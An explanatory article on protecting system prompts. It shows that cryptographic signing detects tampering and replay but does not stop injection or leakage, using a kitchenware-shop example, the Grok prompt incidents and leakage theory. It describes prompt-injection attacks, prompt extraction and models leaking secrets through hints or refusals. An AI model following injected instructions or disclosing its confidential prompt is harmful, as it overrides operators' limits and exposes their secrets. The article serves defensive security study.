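# Confidentiality and integrity of system prompts: why signing does not stop leakage

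## What is a system prompt, and what are the two ways of protecting it?

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a developer gives a language model to read before a user's messages. A language model is a program that takes in a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word, and produces more of them. Companies that build chatbots, coding tools or customer-service assistants on such a model use the system prompt to set its role and tone, describe the tools it can call, and list what it should refuse. A developer can change an assistant's behaviour within minutes by editing its prompt, whereas retraining the model takes time and money.

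Most users never see an assistant's system prompt. The operator may want to keep it secret, which is confidentiality, and may also want to be sure that nobody has altered it, which is integrity. Different techniques protect the two properties, and a prompt can have either one without the other.

Suppose an online kitchenware shop runs its assistant on a commercial language model with this system prompt: "You are the friendly assistant of a kitchenware shop. You may approve refunds of up to $100. If an order arrived late, offer the discount code 4172. Never give the code to anyone else." A stranger gains nothing by learning the assistant's role. A customer who learns the refund limit might trim a claim to fit under it, but the shop would lose far more if someone changed the limit to $10,000. If someone reads the discount code and posts it on a bargain-hunting forum, the shop is harmed even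 though the prompt is unchanged.

### How an application assembles the context window

Suppose a customer writes that a pan arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The shop's application, the software between the customer and the model, first builds a context window, which is all the text the model reads when it produces an answer. The application starts with the system prompt, which it fetches from a file or a database, and adds descriptions of the available tools, such as a function that looks up orders. It then adds the earlier messages of the conversation, any documents it has retrieved (here perhaps the returns policy) and the new message. If the model responds with a request to look up the order, the application runs the lookup, appends the result and gives the longer sequence back to the model. The model keeps no memory between answers, so the application has to include the system prompt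 every time.

OpenAI's guide to its harmony format, the message layout for the company's downloadable gpt-oss models, shows how the pieces become one sequence. Each message consists of a start marker, then a header, a second marker, the content and an end marker. The header names one of five roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool), which the guide ranks in that order for cases where instructions conflict. The developer message holds what most people call the system prompt, while the message labeled "system" holds such things as the current date and how much effort the model should spend on reasoning.

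The guide uses the example of a question about the weather in San Francisco. The sequence begins with the system message, followed by a developer message that asks for a friendly tone and defines some weather functions, and then the user's question. The model's reasoning, its call to a weather function and the function's reply (20 degrees and sunny) come next. The sequence ends with the opening of a new assistant message, which the model completes. The model receives all of this as a single list of numbers, including the markers, such as token 200006, which opens a message.

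### Why role labels are not barriers

The labels have an effect because the model learned in training what tends to follow each one. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces their origin. An early language model given a simple sum might continue with another sum instead of the answer, so users typed "User:" and "Assistant:" into the text to make an answer the likely continuation. Developers later replaced these improvised headings with formal tags that software inserts and users cannot control. The tags are therefore a trustworthy record of where a text came from, but nothing in the model's construction forces it to act on that record. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) calls role labels "conventions, not architectural separation".

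A web form that pastes a visitor's input straight into a database command lets the visitor add commands of their own, a fault known as SQL injection. Programmers can fully prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database engine never executes the input. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that language models have no equivalent remedy because they only ever predict the next token. Developers can mark some of the text as data and train the model to give it less weight, but the underlying mechanism still does not separate data from instructions.

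Ye and colleagues measured how much role tags matter inside four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the traces the tags left. They then applied it to 200 real conversations in which they had put the users' messages inside tool tags. The classifier still gave the user role a probability of 76 to 88 per cent, and the tool role never reached 20 per cent, so the way the text sounded affected the result more than its tag did.

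Tokens also registered less as system text the later they appeared in the context window, and inserting system tags made no difference. The leading commercial models are closed, so outside researchers cannot run this kind of test on them, and the exact figures may not carry over. Developers also train models to rank system instructions above user messages. This training changes what a model tends to do with the texts in its window, but the system prompt and user messages remain together there.

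### What system prompts contain, and how long they are

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, collected 1,309 system prompts from company releases and public repositories and sorted their contents into seven topics:

- the assistant's role and identity
- its capabilities and field of expertise
- its style of communication
- legal, safety and security rules
- technical matters such as tools and the current time
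- general values
- the quality of its answers

Most of the collection, 1,107 prompts, came from single-purpose chatbots like the kitchenware shop's. These prompts averaged 2,841 characters, or under 500 words. Prompts for general products were much longer, averaging 19,345 characters in one repository of 30 prompts.

A system prompt can contain very specific rules. OpenAI told one of its 2026 models never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. According to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026), the rule was added because an earlier attempt at a "nerdy" personality had left the model prone to mentioning such creatures. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues note documented cases of prompts with more sensitive contents, such as database credentials or API keys (passwords that give one program access to another), although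 OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, guidance from a software-security foundation, advises developers to keep these out.

The best-known figures for the length of system prompts come from Kevin Schaul's Washington Post article *See the hidden rules behind AI* (May 2026), which RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) describes. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, had persuaded popular chatbots to disclose their instructions, which ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words per chatbot according to in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»*, a Greek report on the article. A year earlier, Breunig's *Claude's System Prompt* (2025) counted 16,739 words in an extracted prompt for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, compared with 2,218 for ChatGPT running o4-mini. AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat* (2026) puts the extracted prompt of Claude Fable 5 at around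 25,000 words, or about 70 pages, and attributes the growth largely to the instructions added with each new tool.

Anthropic also publishes its prompts, and these are far shorter. Copes, in *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, counted about 3,283 words in the official text for Fable 5. Tool descriptions probably account for much of the gap of more than 20,000 words between the official and extracted versions of the prompt. The Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports a finding by the programmer Simon Willison that Anthropic's published prompts leave these descriptions out. Some of the extracted text could also be wrong, since a model can garble or invent text when repeating its prompt, and AI World advises caution with such texts. The Institute's November 2025 survey lists Anthropic and xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, as companies that publish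 prompts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their most advanced systems.

### Confidentiality, integrity and authenticity

The usual definitions of confidentiality and integrity are in FIPS 199, a 2004 standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which takes them from federal law. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may access and disclose information. Integrity means guarding against improper modification or destruction, and under that law it includes authenticity. NIST's later catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, defines authenticity separately, as being genuine and verifiable. The separate definition is useful for prompts. If an intruder writes a new prompt for the shop's assistant and nobody changes it afterwards, the text is intact, but it did not come from the shop.

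Confidentiality and integrity also face different adversaries. An attacker on confidentiality only needs to read the prompt, and for a public chatbot that can be any customer. Changing the prompt requires access to where the application stores it or to how it is sent to the model, which an employee, a supplier or an intruder may have. When Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, xAI blamed an employee's "unauthorized modification", according to Mother Jones. Keeping the prompt secret from the public does not stop such an insider from changing it. The model cannot be expected to notice either, since it receives authorised and unauthorised edits in the same form. Neumann and colleagues reproduce several changes that xAI made to Grok's prompt within one week of July 2025, adding and deleting rules about political correctness, and the model received each change as new text at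 the top of its window.

Three basic cryptographic tools are relevant to these threats. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text. The common SHA-256 function turns a text of any length into 256 bits, and changing a single digit of the refund limit produces a completely different value. But anyone can compute a hash, so checking it will not detect an intruder who replaces both the prompt and the stored hash. A digital signature solves this problem. The developer computes it from the hash and a private key that nobody else holds, which leaves the prompt itself readable. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

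Encryption scrambles a text so that only someone with the right key can recover it, but by itself it doesn't necessarily prevent changes. In some simple designs, flipping one bit of the scrambled text flips the same bit of the original. The characters 1 and 9 differ by one bit in the standard encoding, so an intruder who knows where the refund limit appears could change $100 to $900 without being able to read the prompt. Engineers therefore normally add an integrity check to encryption.

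A hash is a poor way to hide information, because someone who knows the rest of the shop's prompt can compute the hash for all 10,000 possible discount codes and see which one matches.

Since the two properties are independent, all four combinations occur. "Tamper-evident" here means that a check will reveal a change.

| | Tamper-evident | Not tamper-evident |
|---|---|---|
| **Meant to be secret** | The shop's prompt in a private store, with a signature that the application checks before each use | The shop's prompt in a settings page that any employee can edit without leaving a record |
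| **Public** | The Grok prompts in xAI's public repository, where every version has its own hash | A prompt template in a forum post, which people copy and alter freely |

For Grok, an outsider who has kept an earlier hash can detect a change to the files in the repository, but cannot use the hashes to confirm that the live chatbot runs on those files.

Computer security has treated secrecy and integrity as separate problems since the 1970s. In 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working for the US Air Force at the research organisation MITRE, wrote a formal model of secrecy. It bars users from reading documents above their clearance or writing into documents below it, so that secrets never flow down. A few years later, Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed these rules to protect integrity. In his model, a program may not read from less trustworthy sources or write into more trustworthy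 ones, so that bad data never flows up. In the kitchenware shop, Bell and LaPadula's rules would keep the discount code from reaching a customer, and Biba's would keep a customer's message from getting into the text that sets the refund limit.

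## What does signing a system prompt prove, and which attacks does it stop?

Software companies sign their updates so that a computer can reject a forged one before installing it. Prompt signing applies the same method to a system prompt. The developer digitally signs the approved text, and the application checks the signature before passing the text to the model. A successful check proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these characters. It does not prove that the instructions are sensible or that the model will follow them.

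### From approval to loading

Suppose the kitchenware shop wants to be sure that nobody can quietly raise its refund limit. It could proceed like this:

1. The shop's manager and a colleague approve the final text, with the limit of $100, as version 12.
2. A release program hashes the text together with its version number and expiry date.
3. A signing service, the only program with access to the private key, signs the hash.
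4. An independent timestamping service countersigns the result, so that someone who steals the key later cannot backdate a prompt.
5. The shop distributes the text, the version details and the signature to the database from which its application reads.
6. Before each use, the application recomputes the hash from what it has received and checks the signature with the public key.
7. If the check succeeds, the application loads the prompt into the context window. Otherwise it refuses to start the conversation and alerts the staff.

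If an intruder breaks into the database and changes $100 to $10,000, the application gets a different hash at step 6, and the old signature does not match it. The intruder cannot make a new signature, so the model never receives the altered text.

If the shop keeps the public key in the same database as the prompt, an intruder can still replace that key with their own and sign a new prompt. An intruder who can edit the application can remove the check. The shop therefore has to guard the private key, the public key and the checking code, but it no longer has to guard every copy of the prompt.

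*Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025) gives one of the more detailed published versions of the procedure. It wraps each part of the context window in a "fence", a pair of tags that record the type of content, a trust rating and, optionally, the origin and time. The software sorts the tag entries alphabetically, appends them to the content, hashes the whole with SHA-256 and signs the hash with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. Signer and checker have to agree on one exact form of the text and tags, because a single stray space would change the hash. A gateway, a program between the application and the model, later repeats the calculation and rejects the entire prompt if any part fails.

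Making and checking two fences on a 2020 laptop took only 2.24 milliseconds per request, or 0.043 per cent of total running time. Managing the keys is more of a burden. Peh recommends separate keys for test and live systems and a new service key every 30 to 90 days, with the gateway accepting both old and new keys during the changeover.

An intruder can also replace the current prompt with an older signed one, which is called a replay attack. Suppose version 9, written for a holiday promotion, allowed refunds of up to $500. If an intruder puts version 9 back in the database, its signature is still valid because the text is exactly what the shop signed. To stop this, the application must reject expired prompts or those below a minimum version number. In Peh's verification procedure, the signature covers the timestamp, but the procedure never compares the timestamp with the current time, so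 an old prompt would pass.

### What it means that nobody can forge a signature

Cryptographers define the security of a signature scheme through a game between an attacker and a challenger, who plays the honest signer. The usual standard is existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack (EUF-CMA). The challenger generates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key. The attacker then receives a valid signature on any text they submit, and can choose each text based on the earlier signatures. Finally, the attacker must produce a text m* and a signature σ*.

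The attacker wins if σ* passes the check and m* is not among the submitted texts. If Q is the set of submitted texts and pk the public key, a secure scheme must satisfy

Pr[Verify(pk, m*, σ*) = 1 and m* ∉ Q] ≤ negl(λ)

for every attacker with a realistic amount of computing time. Here λ is the security parameter, which sets the size of the keys, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in λ. For Ed25519, the best known attacks on ordinary computers take roughly 2^128 steps, which is far out of reach.

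An attacker wins by producing just one new text that passes the check, even if it is gibberish, so the guarantee rules out even useless forgeries. An intruder could collect every prompt the shop had ever signed, trick the shop into signing a thousand harmless ones, and still have no valid signature for a prompt with a $10,000 limit.

The guarantee excludes some attacks. An attacker does not win the game by resubmitting an old signed text, so replay needs a separate defence. An attacker also does not win by requesting and getting a signature on a bad text, as an employee with approval rights could. The definition does not cover theft of the private key. The attacker knows every signed text from the start, so the game does not involve keeping the prompt secret.

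### Who checks the signature in the research designs

The published proposals differ most in how much they rely on the model to tell signed commands from unsigned ones. *Signed-Prompt* (Suo, 2024), an early proposal, relies on it entirely. It replaces sensitive words in an authorised user's commands with strings that rarely occur in ordinary language, so that "delete" becomes "toeowx". The model is meant to issue the real deletion command only when it reads "toeowx", and an error command when it reads "delete". Suo tested two versions, GPT-4 with instructions and a retrained smaller model, ChatGLM-6B. Neither executed any unauthorised deletion requests. The GPT-4 version handled all the authorised commands correctly, while the smaller model's success rate ranged from 73 to 100 per cent depending on the type of wording.

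These "signatures" work like a password and use no keys or hashes. Suo acknowledges that the protection ends once an outsider learns the word. The attackers in the tests did not know it. In the GPT-4 version, the word has to appear in the model's instructions, so a leak of the system prompt would reveal it. Integrity here depends on confidentiality, whereas a digital signature stays secure even when everyone can read the text.

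Peh moves the check out of the model and into a gateway, which verifies that a passage's "untrusted" label is authentic, but still relies on the model to treat the passage only as data. In October 2025 Peh tested this on restaurant reviews that contained a false end-of-review marker and an instruction to award a rating of 100. Without fences, the instruction succeeded in 141 of 150 attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 119 of 150 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while with fences it failed every time.

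That result is little evidence that the signatures helped. In the fenced condition, Peh also told the models, in capital letters, never to obey anything in an untrusted fence. No condition combined that instruction with ordinary unsigned tags, so the instruction may account for the whole improvement. All the attempts also used one style of attack, and none adapted to the defence. The signatures did matter in a separate test, where the gateway rejected a forged "trusted" fence inside a review, but Peh ran this test only once. Rejecting broken fences also lets anyone who can post a review block the whole request by including one. Peh lists authentication, integrity and proof of who signed as the design's benefits, but does not claim secrecy. Peh mentions hiding a fence's content from whoever checks it only as an idea for future work.

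*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader framework for AI agents, which are models that can take actions through tools. Its "authenticated prompts" are user messages and tool results whose tags carry a hash. Software checks the hash before the model reads the text, and rejects or logs anything that fails. The system prompt in the worked examples has no hash. Neelou and colleagues compare the method to HMAC, a type of hash that only holders of a shared secret key can compute, but they do not specify a key. Without one, an attacker could alter a message and calculate a matching hash. The hashes in the examples are only eight characters long, or 32 bits, so a computer can try every possibility in minutes. The paper reports no experiments and does not claim that the hashes keep the system prompt secret.

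Two designs from 2026 limit what a model can do even when it misreads its input. In *Protecting Context and Prompts*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) consider agents that write new prompts for themselves as they work. A request to handle a complaint might lead to one prompt for looking up the order and another for issuing a refund. Their system signs each prompt's text together with its identifier, its parent prompt and a policy that lists allowed resources, denied resources and other constraints. The policy of a derived prompt allows only what the parent, the tool and the organisation all allow, and it denies whatever any of them denies. Separate programs, called policy enforcement points, check the signature and the policy before a tool runs.

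The paper's four theorems follow from this rule for combining policies. Permissions can only shrink from parent to child, and a denial passes to all descendants. Chains of prompts cannot exceed a fixed length, and no descendant can reach a resource that the original prompt denied. If the shop's original policy caps refunds at $100, no chain of derived prompts can authorise $10,000, however the model came to write them. Rajagopalan and Rao say the biggest limitation is that the theorems cannot show that the original policy was a good one. They also add a counter that increases with every action, so that an old signed request fails. Another addition is a chain of hashes over the agent's working memory, where each new hash depends on the previous one.

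Their evaluation is less rigorous than their theorems. They report detecting 100 per cent of attacks in six categories with no false alarms, but they give only one representative attack per category and no number of trials. They also come closest to claiming secrecy, writing that attackers cannot steal login tokens and credentials stored in the agent's memory without breaking the hash chain. But a hash chain only reveals that a token has been altered and doesn't stop an attacker from reading it. Their policies can deny access to a password file, but the model can still repeat a password that is already in its context window.

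*From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a member of staff plans the work in advance as a sequence of steps, each naming a tool and limiting its inputs. Software turns the steps into blocks, working from last to first so that each block contains the hash of the next. The staff member signs only the hash of the first block and the total number of blocks. Changing any step would change the signed hash. During the work, ordinary code verifies one step at a time and runs a tool only if the model's request fits that step. For the shop, a step might permit one refund of at most $100 to the card that paid for the order.

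Weng and colleagues prove that an attacker who gets an unauthorised action past this code must either find two different texts with the same hash or break the signature scheme's EUF-CMA security. Their version of the EUF-CMA game covers whole sequences, so reordering signed steps or inserting a new one counts as a forgery.

They also ran the most informative tests in this group. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks in which tools return planted instructions, attacks on DeepSeek-Chat succeeded 69 per cent of the time without the defence and never with it. In 85 further cases, the planted instructions named the right tool but the wrong payee or amount, much like an inflated refund. These attacks always succeeded against GPT-4o-mini without the defence and never with it. Under an attack optimised for Llama3-8B, the model still requested the attacker's tool in 76 per cent of cases, but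 the code blocked the call.

The defence makes the agent somewhat less useful. On 30 simulated company tasks with no attack, the agent fully completed five without the defence and four with it, and its average score fell from 32.8 to 26.9 per cent. The design also excludes open-ended work such as research or coding, because nobody can sign the steps beforehand. In one AgentDojo task, the attack kept succeeding against GPT-4o-mini. The attacker wanted the model to mention a particular hotel in its answer, which requires no tool. Weng and colleagues call this output leakage and say their system does not prevent it. For the same reason, the system would not stop an answer that repeats the system prompt.

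The survey *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2025) describes a related design called "Encrypted Prompt", in which the application attaches a list of permissions to the user's message. A key pair makes any change to the list detectable, and the server checks the permissions before it carries out an action that the model requests. Despite the name, the survey presents the design as a way to block unwanted actions, not to hide text.

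### Why injection leaves a valid signature valid

Prompt injection is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. It is direct when the attacker types it into the conversation, and indirect when it arrives in something the application retrieves, such as a web page or an email. Both kinds add text to the context window without changing the system prompt.

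The signature check takes the public key, the system prompt and the signature as inputs. If a customer tells the shop's assistant that the manager has raised the refund limit for the day, none of these inputs change. The check would still succeed, because the system prompt is authentic, even if the model followed the customer's message instead and approved a $10,000 refund.

Signing the other texts as well does not solve this. The application can sign the customer's message, as in Peh's design, but the signature then proves only that the message came from a customer. A supplier could sign its web pages, but a page containing a malicious visitor comment would still have a valid signature. Signatures also don't determine how much weight the model gives each text. Ye and colleagues found that how a passage sounds can affect the model more than its role tag does, which is a reason not to rely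 on labels alone.

| Threat | Example at the shop | Does signing the system prompt stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | An intruder edits the refund limit in the database | Yes, if the application checks the text just before loading it |
| Rogue instructions | Someone replaces the approved prompt with a new one | Partly: an outsider's prompt fails the check, but one from an employee with signing rights passes |
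| Replay | An intruder restores the old prompt with the $500 limit | Partly: only if the application also checks the version or expiry date |
| Direct injection | A customer's message persuades the model to ignore the limit | No |
| Indirect injection | A retrieved page contains an instruction to issue a refund | No |

Signed permissions like those Rajagopalan and Rao or Weng and colleagues propose can limit the damage from injection, because they apply to the refund itself. The shop could get much of the same benefit without cryptography by programming its refund function to reject any amount over $100. A signature becomes worthwhile when the limit comes from a file that many people or programs can access.

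### The Grok incident of May 2025

The best-known unauthorised change to a system prompt happened at xAI, and the main source for it is the company's own statement, which VentureBeat reproduced. According to that statement, someone modified the prompt of the Grok response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok's replies about "white genocide" followed. xAI said the change violated its internal policies and core values, and acknowledged that it had "circumvented" the company's review process for prompt changes.

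xAI reversed the modification, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported, and announced three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, and it would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The statement did not mention signatures. Nor did it name the person responsible or explain how the change had got past the reviewers.

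Because xAI had published Grok's system prompts, outsiders could compare them with the company's later statements, and within two months they found a discrepancy. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic material. xAI blamed a system prompt and quoted a line from it about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Willison searched the history of the published prompts and did not find that line. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and Willison recommended that it publish each new prompt automatically on release.

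The July incident also shows where a signature check would have to go. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI traced the behaviour to an update in an "upstream code path". If a company signs the prompt file in its repository and other code adds instructions afterwards, the file's signature stays valid even though the model receives the extra text. The application therefore needs to check the complete instructions immediately before sending them to the model. Details that change with each conversation, such as the date, need their own narrow rules because nobody can sign them in advance.

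### Would signing have stopped an insider?

Whether signing would have stopped the May incident depends on what access the employee blamed by xAI had, which xAI has not said. A signature check would have blocked the change if the employee could edit the live prompt but could not use the signing key or switch off the check. This is realistic, since companies often let more people edit a configuration file than approve a release. If the employee had approval rights, the new prompt would have carried a valid signature.

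An incident three months earlier looks more like a lapse than sabotage. In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone for confirmation.

A company can guard against both situations by requiring two people to sign a prompt before the application accepts it. The February employee would then have had to ask someone, and a rogue approver could not act alone. The company can also record every signed prompt in a transparency log, a public or shared list that anyone with access can add to but nobody can remove entries from unnoticed. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) uses such a log for an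 agent's tool requests, which run only after the system has validated, signed, verified and recorded them. For prompts, a log would show when a bad change happened and whose keys had approved it, but would not prevent the change. Neither measure helps against two approvers who agree on a bad prompt, or against an owner who orders one.

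## Why does a correctly signed prompt still leak?

A signed system prompt can leak because the application checks the signature before the model reads the prompt, and that check does not restrict what the model then writes. At the kitchenware shop, for example, a customer whose order arrived on time has heard about the discount code and asks the assistant for its instructions.

Version 12 of the prompt passes the application's checks. The application then places the prompt in the context window as ordinary readable text. It can leave out the signature because the model doesn't use it. To produce an answer, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. Each calculation uses the whole window, including the digits 4172. This time the answer includes the refund limit and the code, and the application sends it to the customer.

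Every check passed, and the customer still has the prompt. The shop could sign its answers as well, but that would only let the customer verify that the code came from the shop.

Encryption Consulting sells signing software, yet it lists system prompt leakage among the threats that signing does not stop. More elaborate designs have the same gap. In the scheme by Weng and colleagues, a controller verifies each signed block of instructions and then releases it to the model in plain form, because the model could not plan the next step without reading it.

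### An unforgeable signature can reveal the whole text

A stronger signature scheme would not help, because the usual standard of strength, unforgeability, puts no limit on what a signature reveals. The proof takes only a few lines. Start with any unforgeable scheme that has a signing algorithm Sign, a checking algorithm Verify, a private key sk and a public key pk. Then define a new scheme whose signatures contain the text itself:

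Sign′(sk, m) = (m, Sign(sk, m))

The new scheme accepts a signature (m′, σ) on a text m if m′ = m and Verify(pk, m, σ) = 1. A valid signature therefore contains the text, so anyone who sees the signature can read the text, and the scheme provides no confidentiality.

The new scheme is as hard to forge as the original. Suppose an attacker, Alice, could forge signatures in the new scheme with probability p. Bob could then use her method to break the original scheme. Whenever Alice asks for a signature on a text, Bob requests an ordinary signature σ on that text from the original signer and gives Alice the text and σ together. If Alice then forges a signature on a new text m*, her forgery contains a value σ* that the original check accepts for m*. Bob never requested a signature on m*, so submitting m* and σ* counts as a forgery in the original scheme, and he succeeds with the same probability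 p. Since the original scheme is unforgeable, p must be negligible.

The construction is close to normal practice, although it looks contrived. Nobody can check a signature without the text, so software publishers usually send the two together.

*Confidential Signatures and Deterministic Signcryption*, by Dent, Fischlin and colleagues, describes the belief that signatures hide the signed text as a common beginner's mistake. The belief rests on two false assumptions, that every scheme hashes the text before signing it and that a one-way hash hides everything about its input. Some schemes deliberately embed part of the text in the signature so that the recipient can recover it. And "one-way" only means that nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to a complete input. A function that printed the first half of a prompt and hashed the second half could still be one-way.

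### How a published signature can give away the discount code

Publishing a signature can make a secret easier to find. Suppose a customer gets the assistant to recite its prompt, but a filter blanks out the four digits of the code. If the customer also has the shop's public key and the signature on version 12, perhaps from a public transparency log, they can test all 10,000 codes by filling in each one and running the signature check on the result, much as they could with a bare hash.

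Only the true text will pass the customer's test. If a wrong text passed, the customer would have a valid signature on a text the shop never signed, which is a forgery that a secure signature scheme rules out. A more secure scheme therefore makes the test more reliable.

Even at the speed Peh measured for a pair of fences, 10,000 checks take only about 22 seconds. They run on the customer's own computer, so the shop cannot limit or notice them, though it might well notice 10,000 guesses typed into the chat.

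The customer must also get every other character of the signed data right, including the version number and expiry date. If there are 100 plausible expiry dates, the search grows to a million checks, which take about 37 minutes. If a whole paragraph is missing, there are usually far too many possibilities to try.

Dent and colleagues regard this kind of leak as inevitable when a text is easy to guess, because anyone can run the checking algorithm on guesses. They therefore define confidential signatures only for high-entropy texts, which are so unpredictable that even the best guess is almost certainly wrong. In their game, the attacker specifies a random procedure that produces a text and a fact about it. The challenger uses it to draw two texts and signs one. The attacker sees the signature and tries to state the fact about the first text. The scheme is confidential if a signature on the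 first text helps the attacker practically no more than a signature on the second.

The result depends on what the attacker knows when choosing how to draw the texts. In full-domain-hash schemes, a common family, anyone can apply the public key to a signature and recover the hash of the text. These schemes satisfy only the weakest version of the definition, in which the attacker chooses before seeing the public key. Fiat–Shamir schemes satisfy the strongest version, in which the attacker has the key and can also collect sample signatures before choosing, but the proof treats the hash function as perfectly random. Neither family protects a four-digit code if the attacker knows the rest of the prompt.

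The simplest remedy is to withhold the signature. Only the application needs it, so the shop can keep it in the same private storage as the prompt.

If the shop wants a public record, it can instead sign a salted commitment. It picks a random 128-bit number r, called a salt, hashes it together with the prompt m to get c = H(r, m), and signs c. It publishes c and the signature but keeps r private. An outsider testing the 10,000 codes must now guess the salt too, which leaves 10,000 × 2^128 combinations. The application knows r, so it can recompute c and check the signature as before. The shop cannot later pass off a different prompt as version 12, because it would need two inputs with the same hash. In a dispute, the shop can show r and m to an auditor.

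The salt has to stay secret for this to work. Dent and colleagues give a construction that also hashes a random salt with the text, but it includes the salt in the signature so that any recipient can check it. They prove that the attacker's advantage is at most

2 · q · ℓ · (2^−k + μ)

where q is the number of hashes the attacker computes and signatures the attacker requests, ℓ the number of signed texts, k the length of the salt in bits and μ the chance that the best single guess at a text is right. With 128-bit salts, one text that has a 2^−128 chance of being guessed, and 2^60 hashes, the bound is 2^−66, which is negligible. For the shop's code, μ is 1/10,000. After 10,000 hashes the bound is about 2, and since an advantage can never exceed 1, it guarantees nothing. The attacker simply reads the salt from the signature and tries every code.

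Withholding the signature or the salt removes a leak that signing created, but the prompt still enters the context window and the model's answers depend on it.

### Why a working prompt always affects the answers

A system that leaks nothing at all about a secret satisfies a condition called noninterference. Researchers at SRI, a research institute in California, developed the theory, in which one part of a system is noninterfering with another if nothing it does can influence what the other later sees. For a system prompt, the condition is that

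P(y | m, x) = P(y | m′, x)

for any two prompts m and m′, any messages x from the customer and any answers y. The customer would then see the same answers, with the same probabilities, whatever the prompt said.

To leak nothing, a system prompt would have to have no effect on the assistant's answers, which would make it useless. The shop's assistant would have to behave identically with a refund limit of $100, a refund limit of $10,000, or instructions about gardening. Developers write system prompts to change answers, and if a prompt changes even one answer, a customer who asks the right question can learn something about it. Many useful systems leak for similar reasons. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009) gives the example of a login page, which has to reject wrong passwords and so reveals what the password is not.

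Secrets also influence language models' answers in ways nobody intended. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories and picked the one that went with a given word. Choosing at random would be right half the time. No story contained the secret word, but the second model was right up to 79 per cent of the time. When the word was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase and polishes a great lens.

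When Holtzman and West asked for short jokes instead, the guesses were no better than chance. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words and a library joke for the other four. This is close to noninterference but falls slightly short, because Opus always told the library joke when it had no secret word. A reader who knew this could infer from the atom joke that there was a secret. The guessing model was not given this information, and the jokes were unrelated to the secret words.

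### How many answers does it take?

Since some leakage is unavoidable, the amount matters. Smith measures it by how much the output helps an attacker who gets one guess at the secret. The vulnerability V of a secret is the probability of its most likely value, and its min-entropy is log2(1/V), measured in bits. If all 10,000 discount codes are equally likely, V is 1/10,000 and the min-entropy is 13.3 bits. The leakage is the min-entropy before the attacker sees the output minus the min-entropy afterwards.

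Researchers had mostly measured leakage with Shannon entropy, which measures average uncertainty. Smith shows that this can be misleading, using a program that outputs the secret in full for one in eight possible values and reveals almost nothing about the others. By the Shannon measure, about seven-eighths of the information stays hidden. Yet an attacker learns the entire secret one time in eight, an unacceptable risk for a shop's discount code.

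For a deterministic system, one that always gives the same output for the same secret, Smith's main result is very simple. The system in effect sorts all possible secrets into groups, one for each output, and the attacker learns only which group the secret is in. If all secrets are equally likely, the attacker's average chance of a correct guess is now the number of possible outputs divided by the number of possible secrets. The leakage is therefore

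log2(number of possible outputs)

A yes/no answer leaks one bit, which doubles the chance of guessing the code from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. Thirteen answers can distinguish at most 2^13 = 8,192 codes, fewer than the 10,000 possible, while fourteen can distinguish up to 16,384. The attacker therefore needs at least 14 answers to be sure of the code.

Fourteen questions are enough only if each one splits the remaining codes roughly in half, for example by asking whether the code is below 5000. Someone who asks whether it is 4172, then whether it is 4173, rules out one code at a time. After 14 questions like these, the chance of naming the code is only 15 in 10,000. Smith similarly compares a password checker with a binary search. Both leak one bit on the first question, but the binary search leaks far more over a long series. The assistant doesn't have to cooperate knowingly, because a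 refusal can serve as a "yes". Zoppi Serpa and colleagues found models that would repeat a list of strings unless the list contained a fragment of the secret.

Two complications arise with chatbots. Their answers involve chance, and a customer can choose each question in light of the previous answers. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, covers both. For a system with random outputs, the greatest possible leakage is

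log2 Σ_y max_m P(y | m)

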